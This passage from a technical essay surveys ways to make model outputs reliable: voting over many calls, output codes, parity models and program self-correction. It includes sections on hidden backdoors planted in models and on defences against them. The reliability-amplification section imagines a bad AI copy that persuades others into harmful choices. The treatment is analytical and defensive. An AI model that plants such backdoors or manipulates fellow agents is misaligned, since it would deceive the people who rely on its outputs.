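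MAKER also discards suspicious replies, a practice that Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. The program threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens (words or fragments of words) or in the wrong format, and sampled again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model failed to account for the smallest disk being on top of the second smallest, gave three moves as legal when only one was, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. Discarding a reply like this turns a likely error into an erasure, which another sample can fill.

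The filter mattered most for errors that coincide. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, they would expect at most one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. They found many more when they kept long replies and repaired faulty formatting, and fewer when they discarded long or badly formatted replies. The stricter program also rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This checked part of the answer as well as its format, so some of the method's success came from checking rather than voting.

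Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and many replies mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. They therefore moved disk 13 onto disk 14, although ten other disks lay on top of disk 14. Some of these replies wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the new list and others wrote it at the end. Replies counted as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position matched, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. Counting only the moves would have combined those votes and made the result closer. The right answer did not win just by luck, since its lead grew when extra samples were drawn afterwards.

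The experiment shows that a cheap model can carry out a million simple steps if votes are taken often enough. There was only one complete run, which by itself would be fairly weak evidence of a 95% success rate, but the steady decline in undecided steps supports the theory behind that figure. The experiment does not show that the model can plan, because the prompt contained the strategy, and a few lines of ordinary code solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the puzzle to test execution alone. Exact matching worked because every step had one correct reply. Voting also required the correct move to be the most likely reply at every step, which is a much stronger condition than a low average error rate.

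### Steps that usually go wrong

A few hard steps can ruin a long task without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy. With k = 3, a step on which each reply is right 60% of the time comes out right only 77% of the time after voting. Ten such steps among a million would cut the chance of complete success to about 7%. A larger k would fix this, but voting makes things worse on a step where 40% of replies are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer. Such a step comes out right 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10.

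Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row holds n red checkers and n blue ones, with one empty cell between the two colours, and the player must swap the colours by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, they put the strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per call and voted with k = 3. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs for n = 11 and in 16% for n = 12. The puzzle with n = 12 takes 168 moves, a tiny fraction of what the 20-disk tower takes.

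The difference is in how the errors are spread across steps. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps and above 50% on a few. Most of these errors came from writing down the new position rather than choosing the move. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

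Pushkin and Abbé conclude that more votes won't help on such steps, and the formula supports this. However, their comparison is incomplete as a criticism of MAKER, because it includes the voting but not the red-flagging. They doubt that discarding suspicious replies would catch errors the model makes with confidence. But a row with a checker too many or too few has the wrong length. A program that counted the checkers, as MAKER's counts the disks, would reject these errors, and the remaining replies might well have a correct majority. It would not catch errors that leave the count unchanged.

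Their own remedy, LEAD, varies the point from which the model starts. It first takes n votes on the next move and accepts a unanimous result. If the votes differ, the model predicts the next eight moves at once, from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD keeps only the sequences that agree with the moves already made, and counts their predictions for the disputed move until one answer leads by three.

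This helps because a step's difficulty can depend on where the call begins. With n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when a call began at that step, 74% when it began one step earlier and 100% when it began two steps earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of runs for n = 12 and 76% for n = 13. For n = 12, LEAD used about 4.4 times as many tokens as stepwise voting.

LEAD can miss a hard step if the first votes all contain the same mistake. This happened so often for GPT-5.2 with n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes from 17 to 70, so that at least one reply was more likely to differ. They also found that different models mostly had trouble with different steps. Mixing models might therefore help more on this puzzle than it did on the legal and medical questions in the previous section, but they didn't test this.

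Someone must also be able to divide the task into steps. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER needs to know the boundaries between steps in advance, while in real work they are irregular and someone has to infer them. They also object to the cost of repeated sampling, but this matters less because three or four calls per step to a cheap model can cost less than one call to an expensive model. The need for known boundaries is a serious limit, though Kar and Kumar argue this without testing it, and their own experiments also use Towers of Hanoi, where the moves are known.

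Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards removing this limit. They had models split multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on how to split each problem, on the answers to the parts and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those that multiplied six-digit numbers. However, multiplication problems still have a single correct answer, unlike tasks such as writing a business plan.

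### When good answers differ

Exact matching often fails on open-ended questions, because ten good answers may all be different and get one vote each. If the answers differ only in wording, a program can group them by meaning. Patel and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and group answers whose lists are similar, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same. Grouping doesn't help when the good answers differ in substance.

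Reliability amplification, which AI alignment researchers have discussed since 2016, replaces the count with a discussion. It grew out of plans to build a capable system from many calls to a weaker one. If each call has a 1% chance of a bad decision, ten calls have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. The proposal starts with an agent that usually acts well but has some small probability ε of acting badly, possibly as badly as an adversary would. The user runs three copies, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. Every copy then marks the proposals it approves of, and the user picks at random among those with the most approvals.

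At least two copies are bad with probability of about 3ε², which is small enough to neglect. Exactly one is bad with probability of about 3ε. If the group then adopts the bad proposal with probability q, the overall failure rate is

3ε × q

Choosing at random means q = 1/3, which leaves the failure rate at ε. If the user can recognise good proposals better than chance, both q and the failure rate fall. With ε = 1% and q = 0.1, for example, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%. A three-copy vote on matching answers would lower it to 0.03%. The user can also treat the group of three as a single, more reliable agent and repeat the procedure with three such groups.

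The ordinary vote does better in redundant computation because all the copies that work properly produce the same value, so agreement identifies it. Suppose instead that an agent picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Copies of this agent have to coordinate on one of the good answers. If they can't, voting can't distinguish the bad answer from the others, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

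The proposal also assumes that the copies are about equally capable. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them to make a harmful choice, or side with whichever of their two proposals has a flaw they cannot see. A faulty circuit cannot influence its neighbours in this way. Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think about the problem itself, because it has to defend its own proposal and criticise two others. Ordinary redundancy multiplies the total work but leaves each calculation unchanged.

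Tasks with many steps are harder still, because an agent may choose its first action as part of a plan it never writes down. If the group adopts that action and the agent later fails, the other copies can't continue the plan because they don't know it. The copies therefore need to agree on each action and also on a plan that any of them could carry out.

The most important objection is that the scheme needs ε to be small on every input. If the agent usually fails on a question, bad copies will usually be in the majority and can approve each other's proposals. With a failure rate of 80% on a question, two or more of the three copies are bad about 90% of the time. In its defense, the proposal targets a different failure, in which an agent's motives occasionally go wrong whatever the question, and it leaves bad inputs to a separate procedure. This makes the scheme consistent but narrower, and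 it is hard to explain why a model's motives would fail at random regardless of the input.

Experiments are needed to show whether models can pick out the good proposal. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different vendors answered 1,754 benchmark questions, debated for two rounds and voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. When another language model read the debates and was allowed to overrule the majority, it overturned more correct results than it fixed wrong ones. The questions had fixed answers and the models had no reason to deceive, so conditions were easier than those the proposal is meant for. The result covers only one judge and one style of debate, but it is evidence against assuming that a model will do better than the vote it is meant to improve.

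### Wrong answers are not crashes

Designs for voting among language models sometimes borrow guarantees from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together when some of them fail. Patel and colleagues at the company Lyzr claim that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f wrong answers, arguing that model errors are like crash faults.

A machine with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while one with a Byzantine fault can send anything, including different messages to different recipients. Established protocols keep a group of 2f + 1 machines in agreement through f crashes. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that a group needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f Byzantine faults. Patel and colleagues choose 2f + 1, arguing that models' errors are diverse and not designed to defeat the vote.

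But a crash leaves an answer missing, which is an erasure, while a wrong answer looks like any other. If agents could only crash, every answer that arrived would be correct, and f + 1 agents would be enough to guarantee one. Crash protocols still use 2f + 1 machines because their members have to make a series of decisions without a central coordinator. Any two majorities of the group share at least one machine, which can pass on what the earlier majority decided.

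*The Six Sigma Agent* nevertheless gives the right number. If at most f of 2f + 1 answers are wrong, at least f + 1 are right, and they win the vote even if all the wrong answers are identical and malicious. This argument holds for any kind of error, but it requires a trusted vote counter that receives every answer directly and can tell which answers match.

The Byzantine problem is harder because there is no central program to count the answers. If one of three machines is faulty, the first might receive "yes" from the second while the third reports that the second sent it "no". Either the second machine sent two different messages or the third sent a false report, and the first can't determine which. Having one program collect all the answers avoids this problem.

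However, the central program in *The Six Sigma Agent* is not entirely trustworthy, because it uses a learned measure of similarity to decide which answers match and a language model to choose the final answer from the winning group. If two invoice totals that differ in one digit end up in the same group, that one model chooses between them, and the guarantee for perfect counters no longer applies.

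*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of networks in which information can go missing. The theory excludes general debate between language models, because the models' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

Even with a perfect counter, the formula 2f + 1 does not predict how often more than f agents will fail. Three agents tolerate one wrong answer, but in the experiment by He and colleagues the majority was wrong on about a quarter of the questions. On the 175 questions where the minority was right, two models from different vendors chose the same wrong answer, though the debate may have caused some of this agreement.

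Patel and colleagues report that up to 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, make only 3.4 errors per million actions. They present this as the result of an evaluation on three business uses, but their appendix derives it from the binomial formula for independent errors, which gives about 1.0 per million for 13 agents. They also report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and their own formula for correlated errors gives about 4,000 errors per million at that level. The correlation would have to be less than about 0.00005 for the same formula to give a result below 3.4.

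## Encoding the output so that errors can be decoded

Voting guards against errors by repeating the same question. Hamming's check digits suggest a more efficient form of redundancy, in which a model answers several different questions about an input and the answers constrain each other. This is possible when the model chooses from a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9.

A classification network usually has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. This amounts to giving each class a codeword with a single 1, called a one-hot code. Any two of these codewords differ in two positions, so the code can't correct a single wrong bit. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give each class a codeword from a code with a larger minimum distance. The network learns to predict each bit of the codeword,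 and the decoder picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted bits. Their example for the ten digits uses 15 bits with a minimum distance of 7, so it corrects any three wrong bits.

### Eight classes in seven bits

Three bits, a, b and c, are enough to number eight classes. A seven-bit code adds four sums, keeping only whether each is odd (1) or even (0):

a, b, c, a + b, a + c, b + c, a + b + c

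Class 110, for example, gets the codeword 1100110. Any two of the eight codewords differ in exactly four positions, so the decoder can correct one wrong bit.

Suppose each bit is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The three uncoded bits are all right with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%. The coded version has at most one wrong bit with probability

0.98⁷ + 7 × 0.02 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 99.2%

Most of the remaining failures have exactly two wrong bits. Three codewords are then equally near, so the decoder can flag the answer as doubtful instead of guessing. Dietterich and Bakiri use a finer version of this signal. Their decoder uses the predicted probability of each bit, and they measure confidence by how much nearer the best codeword is than the second best. With codes of moderate length, this measure identified which answers to trust at least as well as the standard measures did.

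The network has to predict all seven bits from the input. If a program calculated the last four bits from the first three predictions, a mistake in bit a would also make a + b, a + c and a + b + c wrong. The result would be a valid codeword for another class, so the decoder could not detect the error.

### Bits that fail together

In an ordinary network with seven outputs, the outputs tend to make errors together because they all use the same internal features. If a photograph of a wolf produces the features of a husky, every bit on which the two classes' codewords differ is likely to flip, and the network will then output the husky's codeword. The code can correct scattered bit errors, but it can't correct this one because the output is a valid codeword for the wrong animal.

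The gain can disappear even if the average error rate per bit stays at 2%. Suppose the network predicts every bit correctly on 96% of inputs and outputs random bits on the other 4%. Three random bits give the right class one time in eight, and so do seven random bits after decoding, if the decoder breaks ties at random. The three-bit and seven-bit versions are therefore both right 96.5% of the time.

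Dietterich and Bakiri try to design the code so that errors in different bits don't coincide. If the codewords are the rows of a table, each column defines a yes-or-no question that splits the classes into two groups. The rows should be far apart so that the decoder can correct errors. The columns should also be far apart, because the same learning algorithm would make the same mistakes on two identical columns. It would also do so on two opposite columns, since swapping yes and no leaves the problem unchanged. With k classes, this leaves at most 2^(k−1) − 1 usable columns. For three classes there are only three, and a one-hot code already has them all. In the seven-bit code, any two columns differ on four of the eight classes, so they are halfway between identical and opposite.

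In experiments with decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, output codes did significantly better than a single tree on six of eight tasks and about equally well on the other two. Accuracy at pronouncing English letters rose from 70.0% to 74.3%. With neural networks, the codes did significantly better than one output per class on three of five tasks. However, output codes required larger models. For recognising printed letters, the trees for a 207-bit code had 332,383 leaves in total, compared with 2,353 for the single tree.

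Dietterich and Bakiri were puzzled that their method worked. They expected errors in different bits to be strongly correlated, because the same algorithm learned every bit from the same training data, and they named the apparent independence of the errors as the main open question. They suggest that the errors may be less correlated than in an ordinary committee because each bit of a code is a different function, whereas the committee's members all learn the same one. This is plausible, but the predictions for different bits can still all be wrong on the same misleading photograph.

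Later designs also separate the networks. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) splits the code among four networks that share no weights, each predicting a quarter of the bits. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2021) trains all the bit predictors together in a way that makes them more diverse. The 2019 version of that paper also describes choosing columns that share as little information as possible. Separate networks remove shared weights as a cause of error, but they still learn from the same examples.

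### Errors that an attacker chooses

Verma and Swami tested their design against adversarial inputs, which an attacker makes by changing an ordinary input slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In one standard attack, an attacker with full access to the network repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases its error. After this attack, a standard network classified only 8% of handwritten digits correctly. A 16-bit code in a single network raised this to 42%, and splitting a one-hot code between two networks raised it to 38%. A 16-bit code split among four networks reached 93%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, neither change alone exceeded 10%, but together they reached 52%.

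These figures did not hold up against attacks designed for the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen published defences, although the original papers had tried to test them against such attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that an attack with full access and a specially designed loss function (the measure of error that the attacker tries to increase) significantly reduced the robustness of output codes. This shows that a defence can be less robust than reported even if accuracy falls to nearly zero under large enough changes to the image, which Verma and Swami had checked and taken as crucial evidence that the robustness was genuine.

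Coding theory doesn't guarantee this kind of protection, because a code doesn't limit how many bits a small change to the image can flip. The only clear benefit left is higher accuracy on ordinary images, which rose from 86.4% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10. Some of this gain may come from size, since the four networks together had three times as many weights as the standard one.

### Random errors in the weights

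Random hardware faults suit output codes better. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors*, study chips that store a network's weights imprecisely. They write the bits as +1 and −1 and treat both codewords and network outputs as points in space. All distances are divided by the square root of the code's length. Let d be the distance from the chosen class's codeword to the nearest other codeword, u the distance from the error-free output to the chosen codeword, and s the furthest that the weight errors can move the output. The decision stays the same if

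d/2 > u + s

The proof is the same as for nearest-codeword decoding, with points in place of strings.

Dividing by the square root of the length matters when there are many classes. With 100 classes, d is about 0.28 for a one-hot code. Repeating each bit of that code eleven times doesn't change d at all. In a Hadamard code, any two codewords differ in exactly half of their positions, which gives d ≈ 1.41 at any length. (The seven-bit code is the eight-bit Hadamard code without a column that is the same for every class.)

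Yu and colleagues tested these codes by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, for different standard deviations of the noise.

| Code | Bits | No noise | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 100 | 62.8% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| One-hot, repeated | 1,100 | 65.0% | 29.8% | 13.1% | 3.1% |
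| Hadamard | 1,024 | 67.5% | 60.4% | 53.3% | 28.6% |
| Hadamard | 2,048 | 67.9% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 58.8% |

Repetition helped more than expected from its unchanged d, but far less than a Hadamard code of similar length. Yu and colleagues improved on the Hadamard code by adding pairs of exactly opposite codewords, which differ in twice as many bits as other pairs. With 1,024 bits, this raised accuracy at the highest noise level from 28.6% to 36.1%. Too many such pairs make the codewords more correlated, which can lower accuracy.

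*HiER-BLS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of network on four image datasets. Making the codes longer soon stopped improving accuracy when there was no noise, but kept improving it under strong noise.

The theory assumes extremely wide layers and very long codes, and its bound on s can grow exponentially with the number of layers, because each layer passes its errors to the next. Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repair Brain Damage* that a code on the final layer therefore gives only limited protection against weight errors, and they constrain the weights themselves. They are right in principle, though the table shows that the protection can still be large. Their method assumes that only a few weights are faulty, whereas Yu and colleagues disturb all of them, so the two approaches suit different faults. Yu and colleagues also note that they guarantee only agreement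 with the network without weight errors, so the protected network will repeat that network's mistakes, such as classifying a wolf as a husky.

### Coded prediction across servers

Codes can also protect predictions for several inputs at once. Companies with many users run copies of a model on many servers, some of which respond late or fail. *Parity Models* (Kosaian, Rashmi and Venkataraman, 2019) proposes adding one extra server for every two, three or four ordinary ones. Sending every query to two servers would also solve the problem, but at twice the cost.

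Suppose one server computes F(x), another computes F(y), and a third computes F(x + y). If F is linear, then F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y), so if the first server fails, subtracting F(y) from F(x + y) recovers F(x). Neural networks are not linear, and the method fails even for a function as simple as squaring. For the inputs 3 and 4, the third server would return 7² = 49, while the sum of the two squares is 25.

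Kosaian and colleagues therefore put a different network, called a parity model, on the third server. For images, its input is the pixel-by-pixel sum of the two images, and it is trained to output the sum of the ordinary model's two predictions. Each prediction is a list of scores, one per class, so the system can subtract the available list from the parity model's output to estimate the missing one.

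A reconstructed prediction is less accurate than the missing one would have been. With one extra server for every two, the loss was at most 6.5 percentage points on several sets of images and a set of spoken commands. This loss applies only when a prediction is late or missing, so on CIFAR-10, with under 10% of predictions unavailable, overall accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. With one extra server for every four, the drop was up to 4.1 points, because a sum of four images is harder to interpret. The loss was larger on harder tasks. In a test of drawing boxes around birds, the average overlap with the correct box fell from 0.945 to 0.674 for reconstructed predictions. In return, the 99.9th-percentile response time was 38% to 48% shorter than when the extra servers ran ordinary copies of the model.

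Parity models can repair missing answers, called erasures, but not wrong ones. Suppose the two predictions are 3 and 4, and the parity is their sum, 7. If the first prediction is missing, it must be 7 − 4 = 3. If it arrives as 5, the predictions add up to 9 instead of 7, which reveals an error, but any of the three numbers could be wrong.

A second parity can settle this. Kosaian and colleagues describe one that equals the first prediction plus twice the second, here 11, and use it with the first parity to replace two missing answers. The same pair could locate and correct only one wrong answer. If the first prediction arrives as 5, the two sums are 9 and 13, each 2 higher than its parity. An error of 2 in the second prediction would make the sums too high by 2 and 4, and an error in a parity would cause a mismatch with only one sum.

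Parity checks work cleanly only if the parities are exact. A learned parity model's output might be slightly off even when nothing has failed, so the system would have to tolerate small mismatches and would miss small errors. A parity model trained on the ordinary model's predictions also learns to reproduce that model's mistakes.

Work on wrong values has instead applied exact codes inside the network, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, a linear operation. *Safe Use of Neural Networks* (Redinbo, 2023) uses these codes to detect arithmetic errors, and Lu and colleagues now aim to correct faults in both the stored weights and the arithmetic. These checks can't detect a learned error, because a network with badly trained weights still passes them all if it does the multiplication correctly.

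## Recovering an answer from the model's answers to other inputs

Program self-correction can recover the correct output for an input that a model always gets wrong, because it uses only the model's answers to other inputs. Voting can't do this, and neither can an output code if the whole codeword is wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a general version of self-correction in 1990, for ordinary programs with bugs.

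### Correcting a linear function

A function f is linear, in the sense needed here, if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Take f(x) = 3x, with all arithmetic modulo 100, and a program P that should compute f but returns 10 for the input 20, where the right answer is 60. For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

so the user can draw r at random, say 45, and run P on 65 and 45. If P is right on both, it returns 95 and 35, and the difference is 60.

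Suppose P is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, and let x be any input, including one of the wrong ones. Because r is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so is x + r. Each of the two calls therefore fails with probability ε, whatever x is. The two failures may not be independent, since the inputs are related, but the chance of at least one failure is still no more than 2ε. A round gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is above one half if ε is below 1/4. Each round uses a fresh r, so the rounds are independent, and the majority over N rounds is wrong with probability at most

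e^(−2N(1/2 − 2ε)²)

which the user can make as small as desired by adding rounds.

With ε = 10%, each round is right at least 80% of the time on every input. A majority vote over 25 rounds takes 50 calls and is wrong at most about once in 2,700 times. By contrast, a vote on repeated answers to the input 20 would return 10 every time. The proof holds even if an attacker chose which inputs the model gets wrong, as long as the attacker can't predict r.

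The error rate ε must be the rate over uniformly random inputs. A program that is 99% accurate on small numbers may be useless at x + r. The recovery step must also be easier than computing f, or the user could just compute f directly. The definition in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) requires recovery to be asymptotically faster than computing f.

A user can estimate ε without an answer key. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's method. One test draws two random inputs and checks whether P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂). A program that always returns 0 would pass this test, so a second test checks that the answers to neighbouring inputs differ by the right amount, which is 3 in this example. For multiplication modulo a number, the tester almost certainly passes a program that is wrong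 on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails one that is wrong on at least 1 in 16. It may pass or fail a program with an error rate between those two. Unlike comparing repeated runs, these tests can reveal errors that every run shares.

### Addition with three calls

In the modular-addition example of Goldwasser and colleagues, the faulty program also does the recovery step, adding x + u and y − u, so all three calls have to be right. If the program's errors are scattered at random over 15% of inputs, this happens for about 0.85³, or 61%, of the values of u. The majority over repeated trials then has these error rates:

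| Trials | Calls | Error of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 25 | 75 | 12% |
| 101 | 303 | 1% |
| 301 | 903 | 0.003% |

These figures assume that all wrong results are the same. If the wrong results differ from each other, the right answer gets the most votes much sooner.

The errors have to be scattered because the inputs to the three calls are not fully random. The last call always receives two numbers whose sum is x + y, since u cancels. With n = 100 there are 10,000 pairs, of which 100 add up to 72. A program that is wrong on just those 100 pairs is right on 99% of additions, but every trial for 27 + 45 fails at the last call. An attacker allowed to corrupt 15% of the pairs could corrupt every pair for 15 of the 100 possible sums. The first call has a similar weakness, because 27 is always one of its two numbers.

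If the errors are random, about 15 of the 100 pairs that add up to 72 will be wrong, and rarely more than 26. Goldwasser and colleagues' bound includes a term for the chance that the errors are unluckily distributed, and this term shrinks exponentially as n grows.

A different rule would work regardless of which inputs the program gets wrong. The user draws two random numbers u and v, has the program compute (x + u) + (y + v) and u + v, and subtracts the second result from the first. Each call receives a uniformly random pair, so at least 70% of trials are right. But the user needs a reliable way to subtract, and could use it to add x and y without the program.

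Multiplication avoids the problem because the recovery step needs only addition. Warmbrand gives a rule that splits each factor at random into two parts, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, and adds the four products of the parts. Each product has two uniformly random factors. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, a round of four calls is right at least three quarters of the time. By Warmbrand's formula, reducing the risk of a wrong answer to one in a million takes 166 rounds, or 664 calls.

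Networks that learn addition may make errors that cluster around particular sums, and the three-call method fails when errors cluster this way. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tests small networks trained to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000, all of them more than 97% accurate on random problems. They remained generally accurate on harder sets, but accuracy fell as the number of terms grew, especially for sums with difficult carries and for sums close to a change in the number of digits. This evidence is indirect, because the networks learned ordinary addition rather than modular addition.

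### Models with a hidden backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model, such as the secret list in the tax example. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Self-correction avoids this problem because it doesn't need to find the errors. Goldwasser and colleagues use it for what they call local mitigation, which computes a clean label for a given input by querying the suspect model at other inputs.

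In the simplest case, a model predicts a number from n measurements, and the true labels are close to a linear function of those measurements. The rule f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) can't be applied directly, because real measurements lie in a bounded region and x + r may fall outside it. Even if x + r falls inside, its distribution depends on x, so the model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that its answer at x + r is correct.

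The method draws two random points on a straight line through the input x. Along such a line, a linear function changes at a constant rate. If the model returns 5 at distance 2 from x and 6 at distance 4, the value at x is 4. The method repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the results, so a few corrupted answers have little effect.

The points are hard to choose. Each one, taken separately, must be uniformly distributed over the region, because only then is the model likely to be right there. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 centred at x. The share of its volume within distance r of the centre is r^n, so in 50 dimensions less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume lies within distance 1/2 of the centre. Both points are therefore almost always near the surface, and their distances from x typically differ by about 1/50. Extending a line from two such points back to the centre can magnify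 small errors in the labels about a hundredfold.

In general, the error grows in proportion to n. To recover a label to within δ, the method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. But the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labelled data. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled examples. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some labelled examples, a second version can be used, whose error grows as n^0.9 instead of n.

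For a polynomial of degree d, the method draws d + 1 points on a line, and the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable when recovering the true value. The polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre of the ball, equals 1 at the centre but is close to 0 almost everywhere else when n is large. A model that always returns 0 is therefore nearly right on almost every input, but the value at the centre cannot be recovered from its answers.

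### What the defender is promised

The method guarantees that the recovered label will be close to that of a canonical function, which depends on the true labels and the defender's choices but not on the supplied model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalisation. It doesn't guarantee that the label is true. If the tax authority could use such a method, a person on the secret list would get nearly the same score as under an honest supplier. The score could still be wrong, but the supplier could not choose whom it is wrong about. In the basic linear version, the supplier can still decide where the score falls within a margin of δ, and so could affect whether a filing very close to the cut-off is audited.

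The guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε². It assumes nothing else about the model, because an attacker who built the model could violate any further assumption. The other assumptions are about the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control.

Those assumptions are strong. The labels must be close to a linear or low-degree polynomial function, and the inputs must be uniformly distributed over a known region. Tax filings would probably fail both conditions. A defender who knows that the labels are linear can often train a model cheaply, so has less reason to buy one.

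A method that worked for every distribution of inputs and labels would be more useful, but it could not take much less work than learning from scratch. The argument comes from a theorem Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009. A defender could collect a labelled sample, treat it as the whole population, and run the method on it, answering each query from the sample instead of from the model. The method has to work on this sample because it works for every distribution. If the sample is large enough, the result will also be accurate on the real population, so the defender would not have needed the supplied model. The argument doesn't apply to methods that need uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform.

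This approach works only if the labels have a pattern. If a separate coin toss decided each input's label, the model's answers to other inputs would give no information about the label being recovered, and querying the model would be no better than looking at labelled examples.

### Nearby points and random triggers

Randomised smoothing also combines a model's answers at several points, but it uses points close to x. It has worked well in practice against adversarial inputs, where an honestly trained model is right at most points near x and an attacker has found an exception. A backdoored model, however, can be wrong at every point near x. In 10 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the region's radius contains only a ten-billionth of the region's volume, so an attacker can corrupt every point in the ball without noticeably lowering average accuracy. Self-correction is safe from this attack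 because it spreads its queries over the whole region, wherever x is.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f with yes-or-no outputs. A random input from the distribution then becomes the trigger. The attacker builds a second function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

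The trigger must be random. Suppose every function in the class answers yes on exactly one input. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take the function that answers yes on it and change that function to answer yes on a random input instead. The altered function and the trigger would then be indistinguishable from an ordinary function and an ordinary input.

Winning this game amounts to recovering the original answer on the trigger. The defender predicts it from the suspect function's own answers to m − 1 random inputs, repeats this with fresh inputs, and takes a vote among the predictions. This works if the class of possible functions is simple enough, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With a VC dimension of D, each prediction is wrong with probability at most D/m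 if all the sampled answers are correct. The chance that a sample includes an altered answer is at most (m − 1)ε. With D = 1,000, ε = one in a million and m = 30,000, both bounds are about 3%. Both can be small only if ε is far below 1/D, and Christiano and colleagues prove that no defender can do substantially better.

Here the defense relies on the simplicity of the class instead of an algebraic rule. But the VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so for a large network the defense can tolerate only a tiny share of altered inputs. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defender exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even if the defender can read the function's full description. Unlike Goldwasser and colleagues, they let the attacker choose the distribution, and they require the exact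 original answer. The two sets of results are therefore hard to compare, but both depend on the true function having a simple structure.

### Which functions have a rule

Integer, matrix and polynomial multiplication all have random self-reductions, as does raising a number to a power modulo another. *Self-correcting polynomial programs* (Noubir and Nussbaumer, 1996) also lists trigonometric functions and the fast Fourier transform.

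Polynomials show how the cost grows with complexity. For a polynomial P of degree 2, with arithmetic modulo a large prime, the rule is

P(x) = 3P(x + r) − 3P(x + 2r) + P(x + 3r)

For squaring, with x = 5 and r = 2, this gives 3 × 49 − 3 × 81 + 121 = 25. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 calls, and Noubir and Nussbaumer prove that no rule can use fewer. Since every call in a round has to be right, a majority vote is guaranteed to work only if the program's error rate is below about 1/(2(d + 1)), which is 17% for degree 2 and 0.5% for degree 100.

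Making one extra call in each round improves on the vote. In the example, the program's answer for 7 must match the value the rule gives from its answers for 9, 11 and 13, which is 3 × 81 − 3 × 121 + 169 = 49. If the program returned 80 for the square of 9, the rule would give 46, so the user would discard the round and draw a new r. A single wrong answer always causes a mismatch, but two or more can occasionally cancel out. This filter tolerates a higher error rate than the vote and needs fewer calls overall.

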